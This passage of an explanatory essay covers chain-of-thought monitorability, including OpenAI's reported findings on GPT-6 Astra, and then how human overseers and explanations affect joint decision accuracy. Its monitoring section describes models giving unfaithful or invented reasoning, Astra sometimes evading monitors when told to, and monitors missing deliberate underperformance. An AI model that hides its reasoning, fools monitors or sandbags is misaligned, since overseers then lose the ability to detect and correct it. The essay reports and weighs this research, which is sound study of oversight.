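Sparse models cost too much for everyday work, so companies have to test how far they can trust ordinary models' chains of thought. In a common test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the chain of thought reveals the hint's influence.

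Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint isn't always unfaithful. Suppose a model chooses answer B in 20 out of 100 runs without the hint and 60 out of 100 with it. About 20 of those 60 runs would probably have ended in B anyway, so their reasoning may rightly leave out the hint. This problem is worse when a hint has little effect, so researchers usually exclude such cases. *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, for example, requires the change to alter the output in at least 5% of instances.

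In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had an AI model rate chains of thought without using hints. It rated them for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether they contain all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored highly on difficult problems. But an invented argument can also score well on both measures. For example, a model could write "The supplier phoned to confirm its new account, so the payment can go ahead" when there was no such call. The researchers recommend combining their ratings with tests of whether a model can deliberately mislead a monitor.

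#### When a model needs its reasoning

A model may fail to mention a hint because it settled on an answer before it started writing and then made up a justification. If so, monitors should do better on problems the model can't solve without writing out its reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak and colleagues criticised existing tests for not separating what a model tends to write from what it has to write to solve a problem.

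*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (October 2026) separates reasoning a model needs from made-up justifications by comparing answers with and without a chain of thought. For two small models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3-4B, monitoring was imperfect even when the model gave the hinted answer only after writing out its reasoning. Made-up justifications therefore can't explain every failure. The result comes from small models and questions with hints, so it doesn't show how often this happens in agents' work. But it weakens the assumption that reasoning a model needs will always reveal what a monitor is looking for.

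### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's December 2025 study found that two of its large training runs had not noticeably reduced monitorability. Nine months later the company released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The details are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which compares three kinds of monitor:

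| What the monitor sees besides the model's input | Astra's monitorability compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, though the gap narrows for longer chains |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Chain of thought, actions and outputs | Lower at most lengths |

These results come from tests in which nobody encouraged Astra to avoid detection. The decline came mostly from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. At medium reasoning effort, Astra wrote much less than Sol and was less monitorable in almost every test. Comparing chains of the same length helps explain the decline, but a company using the medium setting still has only the shorter text to monitor.

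Length doesn't explain everything. In Patient Opinion, a test on health questions, a change to the input shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed unrelated to the change, so the reasoning was readable but not faithful. Astra's final answers mentioned the change more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that ignored final answers would have missed useful evidence. OpenAI attributes some of Astra's other gains on actions and outputs to flaws in the tests.

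Astra may write less reasoning because it needs less. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra and Sol on maths problems without letting them write any reasoning, and rated each problem's difficulty by how long it takes people. Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. A model that can do more without writing can also do more harm without leaving written evidence, although OpenAI doesn't currently plan to offer Astra with its reasoning switched off.

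Astra also has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, and considered this reassuring. In chains of about 1,000 tokens (small pieces of text), Astra followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. Monitors that also saw its actions usually did much better, but they could not reliably tell when it was deliberately underperforming.

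The cause is unclear. Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra uses a design called recurrent depth, which makes its reasoning less legible. OpenAI is quite confident that design changes don't explain the increase in control, which happened during training as Astra became better able to work without written reasoning. The design may still affect legibility in other ways.

#### Better behaviour or fewer detections

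OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning that it is more likely to respect the limits people set. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol. This indicates better behaviour only if the monitors are as good at detecting Astra's misbehaviour as Sol's. If their detection rate fell from 80% for Sol to 40% for Astra, flags for real misbehaviour would halve even if both models misbehaved equally often.

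The post *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, on the discussion site LessWrong, disputes several of OpenAI's reassuring claims and argues that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour could be a warning sign. It also questions OpenAI's conclusion that Astra can't hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. OpenAI bases this on tests in which monitors always noticed when Astra worked on a hidden problem that required written reasoning. The tests are useful evidence about those problems, but they can't rule out failures in other settings.

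Nothing published shows that detection fell by as much as half in the coding simulation, and monitors can recognise many serious actions without seeing the model's reasoning. The improvement may well be real, but the flags alone are weaker evidence for it than if monitorability had stayed the same. OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in every setting.

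### Whether to keep paying for readable reasoning

Korbak and colleagues made the case for preserving monitorability in July 2025, and presented it as an opportunity that developers could easily lose. Their co-authors included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* points out. The case rests on four claims:

1. Some misbehaviour is hard to recognise from actions alone. A model that deliberately does poor research may look like one that isn't very good at research.
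2. When a model reasons in writing, the text often shows what it is trying to do.
3. Changes in training or design could remove this evidence.
4. Developers should therefore measure monitorability and accept some cost to keep it.

The second claim still has support after Astra. Across OpenAI's tests, monitors that could see the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. The tradeoff also looks modest for running a smaller model for longer, though not for sparse models. OpenAI has released test data and code that other developers can use to measure their own models.

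Critics doubt that the evidence will last. *Astra is hard to monitor*, another LessWrong post, predicts that chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably stop serving its current purpose within a year. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) is more hopeful, but it requires developers to establish, before relying on such monitoring, that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning. Astra makes this condition harder to meet.

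How much a company should rely on a model's written reasoning also depends on what the monitor finds. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 payments are harmful, and a monitor catches 8 of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. About 14% of flagged payments are harmful, compared with 0.2% of cleared ones. If the monitor catches only 4, about 7% of flagged payments and 0.6% of cleared ones are harmful. Flagged payments are still worth investigating, but a cleared payment is about three times as likely to be harmful as before. Suspicious reasoning can therefore justify stopping a payment, but a company shouldn't release a risky payment only because the reasoning looks innocent.

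The two sides agree on more than this dispute suggests. Before Astra's release, OpenAI described monitoring as one of several layers of protection, and it now says that developers need ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning. It is investigating methods for monitoring a model's internal activity. Whenever Astra uses tools, OpenAI monitors its reasoning and actions together, which it says takes significant computing power.

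For the invoice company, the main defense against frauds like the one on invoice 27 should be a rule that blocks payments to unconfirmed accounts, because it works whatever the agent writes. The chain of thought is more useful for problems that no rule covers. Before paying invoice 31, for example, the agent might write that the delivery resembles one from March but has a different number. A monitor could pass that sentence to the manager even though the agent went on to pay.

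The company can test whether this is worth the extra computing by planting some bad invoices and running the monitor with and without access to the chain of thought. If the monitor catches more of them with the text, a slower or slightly less capable agent may be worth accepting. If a new version of the agent writes so little that the results are the same, the extra computing is wasted and the company should spend the money on other checks.

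## The accuracy of the overseer and the system together

A less accurate system can still lead to better decisions if its overseer catches enough of the extra mistakes. Comparing the joint accuracy of each system and its overseer, meaning the share of final decisions that are right, shows whether this happens.

### Calculating joint accuracy

Let $a$ be the system's accuracy, $s$ the share of its right outputs that the overseer accepts, and $c$ the share of its wrong outputs that she catches and corrects. Joint accuracy is then

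$$J = a\,s + (1-a)\,c$$

A right output that she rejects counts as an error. So does a wrong output that she spots but replaces with another wrong one.

Suppose the invoice company can choose between an opaque model that is right 92% of the time and an interpretable one that is right 89% of the time. The manager accepts 98% of right decisions from either model. She catches 20% of the opaque model's errors and 60% of the interpretable model's, because she can follow how it decides. For 1,000 invoices:

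| | Opaque model | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions by the model | 920 | 890 |
| Right decisions she overrules | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| Wrong decisions she corrects | 16 | 66 |
| Right decisions in the end | 917.6 (91.8%) | 938.2 (93.8%) |

The interpretable model makes 30 more mistakes, but the company ends up with about 21 fewer. For the two models to tie, she would have to catch this share of the interpretable model's errors:

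$$\frac{(0.92-0.89)\times 0.98 + 0.08\times 0.20}{0.11} \approx 41\%$$

The interpretable model is therefore better only if the share of errors she catches is at least twice as large as with the opaque model. If understanding the rules also makes her so critical that she accepts only 95% of the right decisions, joint accuracy falls to 91.2% and the opaque model is the better choice.

The opaque model would do slightly better without her, at 92%, because she corrects 16 of its decisions and spoils 18. An overseer who reviews everything improves on the system only if

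$$c > \frac{a(1-s)}{1-a}$$

which is 23% for the opaque model and 16% for the interpretable one.

Joint accuracy counts all errors equally, which can be misleading when some do far more harm than others. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people refused many more unsafe actions, and a few more legitimate ones, when approval requests explained the action's consequence. If those rates held in a workplace where more than about 84% of requests were legitimate, short, uninformative requests would give higher joint accuracy. A company would still prefer the informative requests if the unsafe actions included sending its invoices to a stranger.

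### Do people catch more errors when they can see the model?

The 20% and 60% in the example are invented. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people correct more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

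The model was a linear regression, which predicts an apartment's price by adding up an amount for each feature. Some participants had a version with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others had one with eight. Some saw the amount for each feature, while others saw only the predicted price. The versions predicted the same price for nearly every apartment, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

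In the first experiment, people who saw the inside of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than other people followed those of an eight-feature model whose inside was hidden. On average, participants would have done better to copy the model's price than to adjust it.

The last apartment tested whether participants could spot a large mistake. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and both versions of the model priced it much too high because they added $350,000 per bathroom. Participants who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the price less than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

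The researchers suspected that the visible numbers distracted people from the strange layout. Participants had also just tried to guess the model's prediction, so those who understood the model best may have started from its inflated price. In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw a model, and the disadvantage of visible models disappeared. In the fourth, the researchers left out the guessing step, but people with a visible model still corrected it less, so starting from the model's price can't be the whole explanation. A warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms made people correct the price more, and the difference between visible and hidden models was then not significant.

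These experiments are the closest available test of the choice in the invoice example, and they don't support the increase from 20% to 60%. Participants who could see the model were no better, and sometimes worse, at correcting large errors than those who couldn't. But the participants were laypeople who used one kind of model briefly, and the test of large errors relied on only a few unusual apartments. A manager who works with the same ten rules every day may learn where they fail.

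The researchers benefited from a visible model. They knew it would overprice extra bathrooms because they could see the $350,000, and designed the strange apartments accordingly. An interpretable model may therefore be most useful to someone who studies it in advance and writes warnings for the overseer. A line such as "bank details changed nine days ago" may help the overseer more than reading the model's internals during each decision.

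### Explanations that increase agreement

Before 2020, several studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed that the AI in these studies was more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it would have raised their scores. They ran a fairer test with an AI about as accurate as its users.

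Researchers recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence did better than either, at 89%. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer didn't improve on this, with accuracy at 88%. The researchers found no significant benefit from explanations in the other two tasks either, and explanations written by a person did no better.

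For the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right ($s$ rose) and less accurate when it was wrong ($c$ fell). If the AI is right 84% of the time, a one-point rise in $s$ makes up for a fall of about five points in $c$. Joint accuracy can therefore stay the same while the overseer becomes much worse at catching errors.

Book reviews were an exception, because explanations improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing these obvious mistakes taught people to rely on the AI less.

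Doubting the AI's answer helps only if the overseer can work out a better one. In one experiment, people saw arguments for both possible answers when the AI's confidence was low. They agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

The AI in these experiments was a small language model that is long out of date, but more recent studies find the same problem. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites 2025 experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations increased agreement whether or not the AI was right. It adds that methods such as making people think before they see the AI's answer reduce overreliance but don't make people better at choosing when to rely on the AI.

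*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared tools for checking AI-generated answers. One tool found relevant information, while another used a language model to explain the evidence and recommend a decision. People given the explanation missed more errors. They didn't trust it more than the other tools, but they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more. The paper suggests that they accepted more answers and then inferred that the AI was accurate.

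Srinivasan and Thomason got a better result in their 2025 experiments by giving overly trusting people reasons the AI might be wrong. The content of an explanation evidently matters, so an average over all explanations can hide some that work.

### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, proposed a theory of which explanations work. They argue that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it helps people verify the answer:

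1. To do better than both the system and herself alone, an overseer has to accept the system's right answers and reject its wrong ones.
2. This saves her effort only if checking an answer is easier than solving the problem from scratch.
3. Most explanations describe how the system reached its answer, for instance by listing the most important features. They usually don't establish whether the answer is right.
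4. Many of the tasks that researchers study, such as predicting whether someone will commit another crime, don't allow easy checking with any explanation.
5. Explanations therefore rarely help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone.

An explanation can help an overseer check some answers, such as an AI's claim that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, she has to solve the maze herself. If the AI draws its path, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

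When answers are this easy to check, even a poor system can be useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that chooses the right label for an image only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let people recognise every right answer. Someone who is right 80% of the time on her own would accept the AI's right answers and label the rest herself, which would raise her accuracy to $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 82\%$.

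#### Testing the idea with mazes

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether people check an AI's answers more when checking takes less effort. Across five studies, 731 participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, about as often as people found it themselves.

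Showing the AI's path made no clear difference to how many wrong answers people accepted on small and medium mazes. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they could see the path. Mazes that large take a lot of effort to solve, so the path saved people more work.

When the researchers wrote the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted as many wrong answers as they did with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

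Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. If the AI is wrong one time in five, checking its answer and correcting any mistake earns an average of 10 extra cents per maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people decide whether to check by weighing the effort against the benefit, so overreliance isn't inevitable.

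The conditions were ideal for catching mistakes, though. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path visibly crossed a wall, so anyone who looked carefully would notice. Invoice fraud may be harder to catch, because fraudsters try to make sure that an invoice passes the obvious checks.

#### How well the argument holds up

Fok and Weld compared 29 earlier results. In all five where they thought the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, the person and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing people the AI's answers and confidence without explanations had worked too.

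This is strong support if the classification is sound, but Fok and Weld did the classifying themselves and already knew the results. A better test would measure, before the experiment, how easy the answers are to verify. *Justified or Just Convincing?* proposes such a measure, error verifiability, based on whether a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

An explanation can expose an error even if it doesn't let the overseer fully verify the answer. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to distrust the diagnosis. Fok and Weld accept this but think such cases are uncommon, because a wrong answer often has a plausible explanation. The diagnosis may also be right despite the bad explanation, so the doctor still has to examine the scan herself.

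Overseers can also learn from experience. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers who know that automatic exposure often fails in snow and override it there. A manager who knows that her company's rule list doesn't check for duplicates can look for them in every batch, even though the explanations of individual payments don't mention them. An interpretable model could raise $c$ in this way over several months. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiments spent about 15 minutes on the task, which is too short to measure this effect.

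For individual decisions, however, the argument suggests that the invoice company doesn't need to give up any accuracy to help its manager. To judge invoice 31, she needs to compare its delivery date and goods with those on the March invoice. The company can show her both invoices whether a rule list or an opaque model made the decision.

She also has to look at the two invoices. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, notes that few people inspect the sources an AI links to. The company should therefore show the invoices together on the screen instead of linking to them.

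Checking is harder when an answer combines many facts. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, people judging lists and summaries were somewhat less accurate with either of the new tools than with a plain PDF. The report "40 invoices paid" is such a summary, and one matching purchase order isn't enough to verify it.

### Putting a price on interpretability

If interpretability helps people catch errors, it should reduce the cost of insuring an AI system. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, propose a way to calculate the saving. They start with tail risk, the average loss in the worst few percent of scenarios, and multiply it by

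$$1 - \xi\, g(\zeta)$$

Here $\zeta$ is the level of interpretability, from 0 for a black box to 1 for full transparency. The function $g$ rises from 0 to 1 as interpretability increases, and $\xi$ limits the share of the risk that people can remove. The insurance premium falls by the same proportion as the risk, and the company compares this saving with the cost of making the system more interpretable.

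A case study of AI that reads mammograms set $\xi$ to 0.5 and $g(\zeta)$ to $\zeta^{1.5}$. It also redefined $\zeta$ as the share of mammograms that a radiologist reviews, so it evaluates how much human review to use rather than comparing an interpretable model with a black box. The best share was 33% for routine screening and 46% for patients with symptoms or suspicious results.

These percentages depend heavily on numbers that nobody measured. If radiologists could remove at most a quarter of the risk instead of half, the best shares would fall to about 21% and 29%. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki say that the effect on errors is an assumption of their model and that insurers would need data for each use.

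Their formula also assumes that more interpretability always reduces risk, so it cannot account for Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' finding that people who could see the model corrected its large mistakes less. It does not subtract the right decisions that an overseer spoils, either. An insurer would need estimates of both $s$ and $c$ before it could responsibly offer a discount.

### When the system is more accurate than the overseer

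Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The table shows their average effects as Hedges' g, where 0.5 counts as medium:

| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
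| The same, when the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

In one of the studies Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people did different tasks with equally accurate AI. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right only 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

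Explanations had no significant effect on average. The analysis didn't separate explanations that make checking easy from those that don't, so this result doesn't contradict Fok and Weld. Results also varied greatly between experiments, and most of that variation is unexplained. The experiments are old by AI standards, but the pattern matters more as systems improve, because the AI will outperform the overseer on more tasks.

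The formula shows one reason for this. If an overseer reviews every decision and accepts 98% of the right ones, she has to catch a growing share of the errors just to avoid making things worse:

| System's accuracy | Share of errors she must catch |
|---|---|
| 80% | 8% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 95% | 38% |
| 98% | 98% |
| 99% | More than 100%, so she can't help |

The overseer also has less reason to check the most accurate system, because she would have to examine 100 of its decisions to find one error. Fok and Weld give the extreme case of a system that is right 99.999% of the time and a person who is right 60% of the time. If that person is unsure about one of the system's answers, accepting it is the sensible choice, even if the answer later turns out to be wrong.

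An overseer can improve the results of even a highly accurate system if she can get information it lacks, for instance by phoning a supplier. The improvement then depends on how well she can check an answer, and she may be much better at checking one than at producing it.

She should also review only the decisions where the system is most likely to be wrong. Suppose a model is right about 990 of 1,000 invoices, and software flags 50, including 8 of the 10 errors. The model is right about only 84% of the flagged invoices, so she has a better chance of improving on it there. If she accepts 98% of the right decisions and catches 60% of the errors, joint accuracy rises from 99% to 99.4%. If she applied the same judgment to all 1,000 invoices, it would fall to 97.6%.

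This way of working makes it harder to justify a less accurate interpretable model. If the model's accuracy fell by one percentage point on the 950 invoices that nobody reviews, the company would make about 9 or 10 more mistakes. Even if understanding the model let the manager catch all 8 errors among the flagged invoices, she would correct only about 3 more than before.
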